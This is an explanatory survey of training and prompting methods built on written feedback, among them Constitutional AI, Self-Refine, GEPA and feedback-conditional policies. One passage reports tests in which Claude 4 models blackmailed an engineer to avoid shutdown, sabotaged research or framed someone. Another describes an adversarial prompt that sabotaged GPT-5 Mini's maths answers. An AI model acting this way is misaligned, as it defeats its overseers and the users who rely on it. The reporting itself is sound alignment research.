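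Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to make the revisions more varied, which would help in the later reinforcement learning stage, but they did not measure variety.

To test whether the critiques mattered, the researchers had models write revisions without them. Smaller models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models the difference was barely noticeable, though it always slightly favoured the critiques. In samples from the 52-billion-parameter model, the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, the revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers.

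One likely reason is that the revision instruction already specifies what to remove. A model that can recognise illegal advice can remove it without describing it first. In the ILF experiments, the request to try again without a critique did not identify the fault, so a human critique had more to add. For large models, the supervised half is therefore mostly evidence that a written principle can steer a revision, and only weak evidence that critiques help.

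Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in the main experiments because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Inaccurate critiques weaken this rationale, because if a critique is wrong and the revision is good, the critique probably does not explain the revision.

Crowdworkers then compared the trained models in conversation. The researchers turned the workers' choices into Elo scores, a type of rating from chess that rises when a model wins a comparison. The model from the supervised half was more helpful and less harmful than a pretrained model, and less harmful than the model trained with RLHF for helpfulness alone. However, it was more harmful than the model trained with RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either RLHF model.

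Bai and colleagues designed the first half of Constitutional AI mainly to give the second half, reinforcement learning, a better starting point, so that it would need less trial and error.

### The second half trains a preference model

The second half has four steps.

1. The model from the supervised half answers each red-team prompt twice.
2. Another model reads both answers and a principle, drawn from a second list of 16, and chooses between option A and option B. It has usually only been pretrained.
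3. A preference model learns from these 182,831 comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model from the supervised half to write answers that score highly.

The label in the second step is a probability. If the judging model gives option A 70% and option B 30%, the preference model learns that A should win 70% of the time. This worked much better than recording only the winner, probably because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

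There are no critiques or revisions here. In one variant, the judge writes out its reasoning before choosing (chain-of-thought prompting), but only the probability goes into the training data. The reasoning tended to end in a firm verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a gap of 4.6 between the two scores, while a 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.4. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme answers.

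Before relying on a model to choose between answers, Bai and colleagues tested it on 438 pairs they had ranked themselves. Chain-of-thought prompting clearly improved larger models' choices. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

Reinforcement learning reversed the earlier result. Crowdworkers found the constitutional models less harmful than both the model from the supervised stage and the model trained with RLHF on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models almost never gave evasive answers. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the RLHF model replied that it could not respond, while the constitutional model discussed racial bias in arrests, charges, sentencing and legal defence.

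Part of the lead over RLHF may come from a change in the instructions to crowdworkers. For these tests, they were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The harmlessness comparisons used to train the RLHF model were collected earlier, when workers chose only the more harmless answer, so that model was tested against a different standard from the one it was trained on. Workers still rated the model from the supervised half as more harmful than the RLHF model in the same test, which makes its weaker result more convincing.

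The comparison between the two halves is also somewhat uneven, because reinforcement learning used all the prompts from the supervised half plus another 965,000 that a model had generated. Bai and colleagues did not test whether more revisions, or a second round of them, would have narrowed the gap.

### Over-training

When reinforcement learning went on too long, the models showed the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured. Some answers became too harsh toward the user, and others included the same comforting phrases whatever the prompt. Asked about white superiority, one model rejected the idea, then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen if the user wanted to talk more. The preference model presumably scored such phrases highly, so the models learned to use them even where they made no sense.

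Bai and colleagues made several changes that seemed to help. They rewrote some principles to warn the judge against answers that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", drew from all 16 principles instead of just one, and kept the judge's probabilities moderate. The evidence is mostly their own impression of the answers.

The first remedy is easy to apply, which is an advantage of written principles. With human comparisons, a developer who notices preachy answers has to collect new labels under new instructions. With written principles, the developer can edit a sentence and have a model relabel everything. But someone still has to notice the fault, and Bai and colleagues point out that their method makes it easier to release models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

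### Replications on small open models

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both halves with Llama 3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang first fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own revisions. For the second half, Zhang used DPO with GPT-4o as the prompted judge. The table compares the final model with the one fine-tuned only to follow instructions. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups on a scale of 1 to 10.

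| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded (HEx-PHI test) | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first answer | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up answer | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The model became much safer, though it still complied with more than 40% of harmful requests. Most of the loss in helpfulness was in the follow-up answers. Zhang evaluated only the finished model, so it is unclear how much of either change came from the revisions and how much from GPT-4o's choices.

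The finished model would also end an answer by inviting further questions and wishing the user a great day, with a smiley, and then repeat this over and over. Zhang traced the problem to the first half, where many revisions contained repeated emojis, and the small model had learned the repetition along with the safer content.

This failure can occur without a reward model because supervised fine-tuning makes everything in a revision more probable, including faults that no critique mentioned. Bai and colleagues also used every revision, but they mixed in ordinary helpful answers. Zhang attributes the difference to model size and suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. Testing one model at one size cannot establish that, especially since the two experiments also used different data.

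In a follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to clean the revisions before fine-tuning and the pairs of answers before DPO. It removed emojis, loops and broken-off endings, under instructions not to change whether an answer refused or complied. Training then ran smoothly, and the share of pairs in which the trained model's implicit reward favoured the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%. But Zhang had not yet tested the finished model for helpfulness, harmlessness or repetition, and acknowledged that some repetition might remain.

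Small models can also fail earlier, at the critique. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful prompts, using one critique, one revision and no training afterwards. They first disabled the models' refusals by suppressing a single direction in each model's internal activations.

The two models built on Llama produced far fewer harmful answers after revision. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 improved little, mostly because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques included suggestions for making a harmful answer more effective. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but added warnings without removing the harmful content.

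Chacón Menke and Phan conclude that the method's success may depend on a model's architecture and reasoning ability. However, suppressing refusals had also damaged Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 more than the other models. On a test of everyday moral judgement, Qwen-2.5 fell from 74% to 54%, close to chance, because it almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. It still did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. So a model may be able to pick the safer of two answers, as the second stage of Constitutional AI requires, but still be unable to write the critiques identifying harm that the first stage needs.

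### Who writes the feedback, and what people can inspect

ILF needs a human critique of every answer, whereas in Constitutional AI people write the principles once and a model writes all the critiques. Bai and colleagues still relied on 42,496 human-written red-team prompts and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Human feedback can also be more specific than a written principle. A human critic can tell the model that a summary omits a particular fact, whereas a principle names only a type of fault, and the model has to find the fault in its own answer. Its critique can include only faults it can already recognise, so it may miss some that a person would notice. Constitutional AI is therefore best suited to faults that a model can identify when prompted but does not avoid by default, such as giving advice on shoplifting. It is less suited to subtle factual errors, which the model often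 cannot identify even when prompted.

The advantage of principles is that people can read all of them. Sixteen pairs of instructions fit on two or three pages, whereas 5,000 critiques are hard to summarise, and tens of thousands of preference labels are harder still. Anthropic made this point in its 2023 account of how it used the method for Claude, its family of models. But people can't know what the model learned just by reading the principles, because the method applies them through some 731,000 critiques, many of them inaccurate, and, in its second half, through 182,831 choices by another model. People still have to examine the model's behaviour to judge the result.

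### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Anthropic's current constitution is a different sort of document. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in its system prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the text was part of the model's training. Anthropic published the full constitution, which is more than 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026.

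The older version of the constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one, *Claude’s Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, explains its reasons and generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. They worry about how narrow rules generalise. A model that always recommends professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They keep a few absolute prohibitions and acknowledge that Anthropic's training methods are "imperfect and imprecise".

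Anthropic's announcement of the new constitution only outlines how training uses it. Claude writes documents that teach the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, and answers that follow it, and also ranks possible answers. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself, described creating and grading training data as a more important use of such documents than placing them in a prompt. Because the process includes grading and ranking, it still relies on a prompted judge.

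*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic report about a failure in the Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
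|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios, selected by a prompted judge | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers written under an added ethical instruction | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, rewritten to fit the constitution | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

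The advice dataset is built in much the same way as the supervised half of Constitutional AI. Claude drafts an answer, then reviews the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better. This last step accounted for most of the improvement, even though Claude had already been told to follow the constitution when drafting. The pipeline does not include a separate written critique, which is consistent with the earlier finding that large models revise about as well without one.

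The result is also stronger evidence of generalisation than the 2022 scores, because the user faces the dilemma in the training conversations, while in the tests the model itself can misbehave. Selecting answers with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked worse than selecting them with a prompted judge. Kutasov and colleagues think this preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations. Here, rewriting an answer according to a text worked better than choosing among answers by score.

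The company also trains on invented documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in smaller models the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This method uses no feedback on the model's own answers, so it is an alternative to the critique loop.

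These techniques do not replace a reward model. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's alignment to documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, and they refer to a preference model for RLHF. They used the techniques for every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 up to their report in May 2026, but they do not believe the techniques would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. They also cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

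Anthropic has not disclosed how much constitution-based data goes into a production model or how much that data contributes compared with human feedback. It also has not said whether Claude's rankings train a preference model, as in 2022, or are used to train the policy some other way. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique from outside the company, argues that these details matter more now because much of the constitution is deliberately vague. It asks for at least an overview like the one Anthropic gave in 2023, and for data on how the new constitution changes behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues provide some of that data for their experiments. They list making reinforcement learning rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

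## Self-critique and prompt revision without training

In Constitutional AI, a model's critiques of its own answers help produce training data. Self-Refine uses the same kind of critique without training. The model critiques and revises its answer before the user sees it, and it starts afresh with each request. GEPA, a later method, uses written reflection on failures to rewrite the prompt, so lessons from one case carry over to the next. Neither method changes the model's weights or trains a reward model, though GEPA relies on numerical scores throughout.

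### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three tasks, each with its own prompt and a few worked examples.

1. The model answers the request.
2. It critiques the answer. The examples show critiques that point to a particular phrase and propose a concrete change.
3. It revises the answer, with all the earlier answers and critiques in its input.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the critique contains a signal to stop, such as a score, or until they reach a set limit, which was four passes in the experiments. In one example, the model wrote a program that used a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. It then criticized the loop as slow, suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, and rewrote the program to compute the sum in a single line.

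The table shows the results for GPT-4 on all seven tasks.

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a text | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Reply in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Make code run faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Make code more readable | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Solve maths word problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Invent an acronym | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |

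Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points, but this combines different measures. For code speed, the figures are the share of programs that the model optimised. For conversation, they are the shares of head-to-head comparisons won by the original and revised responses. These add up to 100%, so a gap of 49 points means that the revision won about three times in four.

The researchers also tracked scores after each pass, averaged over three models.

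| Task | First answer | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make code run faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reverse the sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Use all the given concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

For code and for the given concepts, more than half of the gain came from the first pass. The gains for sentiment were small and fairly even.

The critiques helped somewhat. When asked to make code faster, ChatGPT optimised 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 24.8% when it revised without a critique, 26.0% with a generic critique and 27.5% with a specific one. People also preferred Self-Refine's output to all four answers that ChatGPT generated without refining them. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, could not run the loop. It often failed to write critiques in the required format, and when given a good critique, it tended to repeat its old answer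 or invent a conversation.

Self-Refine sometimes prompts the model to judge its own answers. When generating acronyms, for example, a revision might be easier to pronounce but less relevant, so the model scored its answers on several qualities, and the scores determined which one to return. The model could therefore raise its scores without improving the answer. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Self-Refine used, had also already been trained with RLHF, as had the critic in Constitutional AI.

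### The dispute over self-correction

Self-Refine improved results on every task except maths. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of the maths answers, so the model had almost no useful feedback for revising them. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain was more than 5 points.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this outside information matters. Earlier studies had reported large gains on reasoning tests, but their programs compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising once they matched, so a revision could fix a wrong answer but never spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this comparison, allowing up to two passes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

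| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops at the correct answer | No outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, questions needing several facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, questions needing several facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

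Reaching the scores in the middle column takes little ability. Each question in the common-sense test has five options. If a program guessed at random among the other four whenever GPT-3.5 was wrong, and got two guesses, it would find the right answer half the time and raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's critiques and revisions raised it to 89.7%.

Without the correct answers, the model has to decide whether its own answer is wrong, and it often gets this wrong. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5, spends $75 on them in 30 days. When asked to find problems with its answer, it reported a calculation mistake and changed the result to a wrong one.

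The wording of that request accounts for some of the drop in scores, because it implies that the answer has a problem. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its scores after two passes were only half a percentage point below the original on both tests, a difference of one question out of 200 on each. A neutral prompt can therefore prevent most of the drop, but it did not improve the scores.

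Huang and colleagues raise two other objections. The first is that Self-Refine's original instruction for writing a sentence from given concepts did not clearly say that the sentence had to include all of them, while the critique step checked for missing ones. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. With a clearer first instruction, the model covered 81.8% at the first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%. The second objection concerns the amount of computation used. When several copies of a model debated maths problems, they got 83.0% right using nine answers per problem, while a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%.

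These experiments covered reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that self-correction may work better for style or safety, because models can judge whether an answer is inappropriate more reliably than whether an argument is valid. This fits the results of Constitutional AI, where even inaccurate critiques usually made answers less harmful. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance settles at a stable level when a model repeats self-correction. Further passes then do little harm, but performance can still be poor at that level.

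### What newer models can do

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and often check their work along the way. An additional critique might therefore add little, or it might work better because these models are better at checking.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 hard problems in fields such as mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Models could revise their answers over five turns.

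Without feedback, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower. It wrote 70% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn, and in one example it mostly confirmed that its earlier answer was consistent. Some models did better in particular fields. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law.

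*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on problems whose answers are easy to check. One test asked for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. With one revision and no outside information, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

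Revision helped Gemini 2.5 Pro little on expert knowledge questions. On a multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, it corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. Haiku did worse after revision in a word-association game, where it changed its clue on 99% of turns. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with an equal number of fresh attempts, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

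*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports gains for two reasoning models. On a test of inferring causes from correlations, Phi-4-reasoning improved from 74.0% to 78.3%, and gpt-oss-20b improved from 82.5% to 84.1% on yes-or-no questions. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found gains on average, both with and without outside sources, though results were steadier with them.

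The most impressive results have come from mathematical proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts how Huang and Yang reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 by using publicly available models in a loop of verification and revision. Aletheia, a later system, extended this approach to research mathematics by assigning generation, verification and revision to separate agents. The general claim that language models cannot correct their reasoning is therefore out of date. However, DeepSeekMath-V2, another successful proof system, does not rely on prompting alone. Its developers trained verifiers for it, so it would not count as a method without a trained scorer.

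### Finding an error and repairing it

The results make more sense if finding an error and correcting it are treated as separate skills. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured both in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. The models they tested generally struggled to find the mistake in a chain of reasoning, even when it was unambiguous. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was, performance rose on all five reasoning tasks.

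Self-Refine's failures show a similar pattern, with most coming from the critique. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which the loop had not improved a program or a maths solution. The critique located the error wrongly in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model misapplied a good critique in only 6%.

*RefineBench* provides a comparison for newer models. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist, without saying which items it had missed, its final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. When they told models which items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4% in five turns. When they gave models only half of the checklist, the models fixed those items but still missed many of the others.

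Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can revise but do not identify what to fix. This probably overstates the models' weakness at finding errors, because many checklists were derived from reference answers. A checklist item may reveal part of the solution, or ask for a point that a competent person would not have known to include. The comparison is still relevant to alignment, because a model that can't infer what its evaluators want may follow their criteria well once someone writes them down.

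A model can sometimes correct an error without first identifying it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them when asked to try again. When it was also given its own guess about where the error was, it corrected 13%. The guess may have been wrong, or it may have kept the model focused on a faulty line of reasoning. The most accurate model in the study, from DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors, perhaps because the few it made were the hardest. These rates do not account for any correct answers that the models made wrong.

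Self-critique cannot supply a fact the model lacks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, identifies feedback quality as the main bottleneck and notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. Test results, retrieved documents or a human critic can provide the missing information.

### GEPA: many rounds of prompt revision

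Self-Refine discards its critiques after each request. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses feedback from many requests to improve the instructions a model receives with every request. It needs a starting prompt, a set of example tasks, and a function that returns a numerical score and, where possible, written feedback. It sets aside some tasks for validation, scores the starting prompt on each of them, and then repeats the following steps.

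1. **Choose a prompt to revise.** The program finds the prompts that have the best score so far on at least one validation task. It removes any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere, then draws one at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks.
2. **Try it.** The model uses the prompt on three training tasks. The program records its reasoning, its answers, the scores and the written feedback.
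3. **Reflect.** A language model reads this record and writes a new prompt. Its instructions ask it to include specialised facts and any general strategy that worked.
4. **Test the revision.** The model repeats the three tasks with the new prompt. If the score does not improve, the program discards the revision. If it does, the program scores the new prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the collection.

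When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

GEPA's reflections are in words, but it uses numerical scores to choose which prompts to keep, which to revise further and which to return as the final prompt. It avoids training a reward model because it assumes a score is already available. For many of its test tasks, a program can calculate the score by comparing the result with a known answer. For a goal such as honesty or tact, someone would have to supply the scores, perhaps by prompting a language model to act as a judge.

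Keeping several prompts helps the search. If one prompt handles dates well and another handles names well, the program keeps both, even if a third has a higher average score. With the open model Qwen3-8B on four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always revised the best prompt.

TextGrad, an earlier method, treats written criticism as a kind of gradient, passes it back through a system, and revises only the current best version. Feedback Descent uses pairwise comparisons, each with a written explanation, so it does not need a numerical score.

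### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores a group of answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. Both started from Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts) per task, and GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
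| Following precise output instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Finding the evidence for a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other maths | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA did better on five of the six tasks. It used most of its rollouts for validation and learned from only 79 to 737 of them.

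The two largest leads were on the document-search tasks. In those tasks, the written feedback listed the relevant documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. The methods therefore differed in the information they received as well as in whether they changed the prompt or the weights. The gains may come as much from the richer feedback as from prompt revision.

The reinforcement learning runs were also fairly short. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work often uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. In most of their runs, GRPO adjusted only a small set of added weights, although the gap was similar when they trained all the weights on a version of the evidence task. Their results show that prompt revision can achieve more with a small budget, but not which method would do better with a large one. GRPO's lead on competition maths suggests that some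 skills are hard to convey through instructions, but that lead is uncertain because 6 points on a test of 30 problems is about two problems.

### A privacy instruction over three rounds

Of the six tasks, the privacy task is the closest to alignment. A user sends a query to a trusted model, which rewrites it before passing it to a more powerful outside model. The score rewards a useful final answer and penalises the release of personal information. Agrawal and colleagues print the rewriting instruction as it stood at several stages of a run.

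| Version | Score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 82.26 | Asks for a privacy-preserving request that lets the outside model help |
| First revision | 90.99 | Lists details to omit or generalise, such as names, places, dates and links; asks for the purpose to stay clear and for an explanation |
| Second revision | 94.44 | Adds advice for particular tasks, such as summarising a user's essay instead of forwarding it, and labelling invented characters as fictional |
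| Third revision | 94.67 | Forbids lightly disguised names; asks for roles such as "a business contact" instead |

For example, the second revision tells the model to write "an interdisciplinary health minor" in place of a course code. The first revision had not clearly covered course codes, which are not names, dates or places. The third revision is more detailed still, but it raised the score by only 0.23 points. With 111 validation cases, that is about a quarter of one case, which could easily be chance.

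The feedback consisted only of the two parts of the score, one for quality and one for leaked information. No one wrote critiques of the individual rewrites, so the reflecting model had to work out what had gone wrong from the queries and rewrites, and turn this into general rules.

The final prompt also has a fault that its score does not reflect. It gives a person's full name as an example of what to remove. The name apparently came from one of the training queries, so an instruction meant to protect private information may have preserved some. Anyone who reads the prompt can spot the name and delete it, but it would be much harder to find if training had put it into the model's weights.

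### What these methods offer for alignment

Because the changes are stored as text, a developer can keep every version of a prompt, compare them and restore an old one. The developer can also use a prompt with another model. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points. A correction might therefore still work after a developer replaces the model, though the new model may respond differently to the same words.

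As with Anthropic's constitution, however, reading a prompt is not enough to predict its effects. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt included a few pieces of trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and a slightly reworded instruction about the answer's format. A reviewer would probably have thought it odd but harmless. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of its answer.

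Because the weights stay the same, the new behaviour lasts only as long as the prompt is present. If an application leaves out the privacy instruction, the model reverts to its original behaviour, and anyone who can run the model directly can leave the instruction out on purpose. Self-Refine must also repeat its loop for every new request, which takes up to nine model calls for four passes.

Revising a prompt may also improve a model less than training can. In tests on short stories and research plans, Ye and Benton found that prompt revision recovered none of the improvement available from reinforcement learning for Qwen3-8B, and 25% of it for Claude Haiku 4.5.

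## Training on answers paired with their critiques

A prompt improved by GEPA has to accompany every request, and ILF needs a model that can use each critique to write a better answer. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used critiques to change a model's weights without needing revised answers. Their feedback-conditional policy (FCP) trains on the original answers, good and bad, with each answer's critique placed in the prompt. The model learns which kinds of answers receive which kinds of critiques. At test time, the prompt contains praise, such as "Correct and clear", and the model writes an answer likely to receive it.

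Bad answers are useful training data under this approach. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) made the same point about numerical rewards, arguing that an action with a mediocre result is a correct example of how to get a mediocre result. FCP uses a written comment in place of the number.

### The target

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and P(f|x,y) the chance that the critic responds with feedback f. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer, given that it drew f, is

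P(y | x, f) = π(y | x) · P(f | x, y) / Σ π(y′ | x) · P(f | x, y′)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Suppose the model writes answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the critic praises A 20% of the time and B 80%. The products are 0.14 and 0.24, so B makes up 0.24/0.38 of the praised answers, or about 63%. If the critic criticises whatever it does not praise, A makes up 90% of the criticised answers.

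Nobody can write answers from this distribution directly, because the critic judges only finished answers and the model writes one token at a time. But if the model answers and the critic comments, the resulting pairs occur in the right proportions. FCP fits them with supervised fine-tuning, using the loss

loss = − log π_θ(y | x, f)

averaged over the pairs, where π_θ is the model in training. Nothing in the loss marks a critique as good or bad. The model has to interpret it using what it already knows about language.

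Luo and colleagues prove that the target for praise also maximises the RLHF objective when β is 1 and the reward is log P(praise|x,y), which rises with the probability that the critic praises the answer. In the example, that reward is −1.61 for A and −0.22 for B. FCP's target therefore implies a reward, even though FCP trains no scorer. If the critic praises every correct answer and no incorrect one, the target is the starting model restricted to correct answers, which is also the target of fine-tuning on correct answers alone.

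### The offline and online stages

The experiments used mathematics and general reasoning problems. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and the critic was GPT-5-nano.

1. **Offline.** The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers dropped problems where all eight were right or all eight were wrong, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano critiqued them, and the model trained on all the pairs.
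2. **Online.** The model received a piece of praise drawn from a pool and wrote four answers to each problem. GPT-5-nano wrote a new critique of each answer, and the model trained on the answer with the critique it had actually received. The updated model then repeated the process.

If the model gets a problem wrong after a prompt containing praise, its answer enters the training data paired with a criticism. The model can thus learn not to associate such answers with praise.

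Repeating the online stage also strengthens the critic's influence. If the praise is always the same and the model fits each target exactly, each pass multiplies every answer's probability by P(praise|x,y) and then rescales the results. In the example, B's share rises from 63% after one pass to 87% after two and 96% after three. Running k passes has the same effect as dividing β by k in the RLHF objective, so the optimisation pressure grows even though nobody computes a reward.

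The critiques were less detailed than the method allows. GPT-5-nano wrote them under instructions to summarise an answer's quality using only adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where the answer went wrong. A typical critique might call an answer correct and clear but too long, much like a set of grades written as words.

Luo and colleagues describe FCP as working without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering. The loss needs none of these, but the full procedure used all three to some extent. The critic received the correct final answer, the offline stage selected answers by correctness, and the critic's scores from 0 to 10 determined which comments went into the pool of praise.

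### Comparison with reward-based training

The researchers compared FCP with fine-tuning on correct answers only and with GRPO, which used GPT-5-nano's scores as its reward. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
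| FCP, offline stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

In offline training, keeping wrong answers with their critiques worked slightly worse than discarding the wrong answers. After the online stage, FCP matched GRPO. FCP's 0.3-point leads over the best reward-based results mean little, because changing only the batch size moved its mathematics average from 35.3% to 38.7%, and the experiments covered only one starting model.

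Because GRPO's scores came from the same critic, this is a fair comparison of written critiques with numerical scores, and here the critiques brought no clear advantage. One likely reason is that they were vague. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) suggests another reason, which is that methods like FCP treat feedback as a goal and do not use it to work out which part of an answer caused it to fail. Training on a bad answer makes the whole answer more probable under its critique, even if the critique identifies the one wrong step.

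FCP can also use cruder feedback. When GPT-5-nano imitated ordinary users, with remarks such as "I'm satisfied with the final result", the average mathematics score was 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for reviewer-style critiques under the same settings. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest that cheap user comments could provide much of the training data. However, GPT-5-nano had the correct answer in its prompt, and real users often do not know whether an answer is right.

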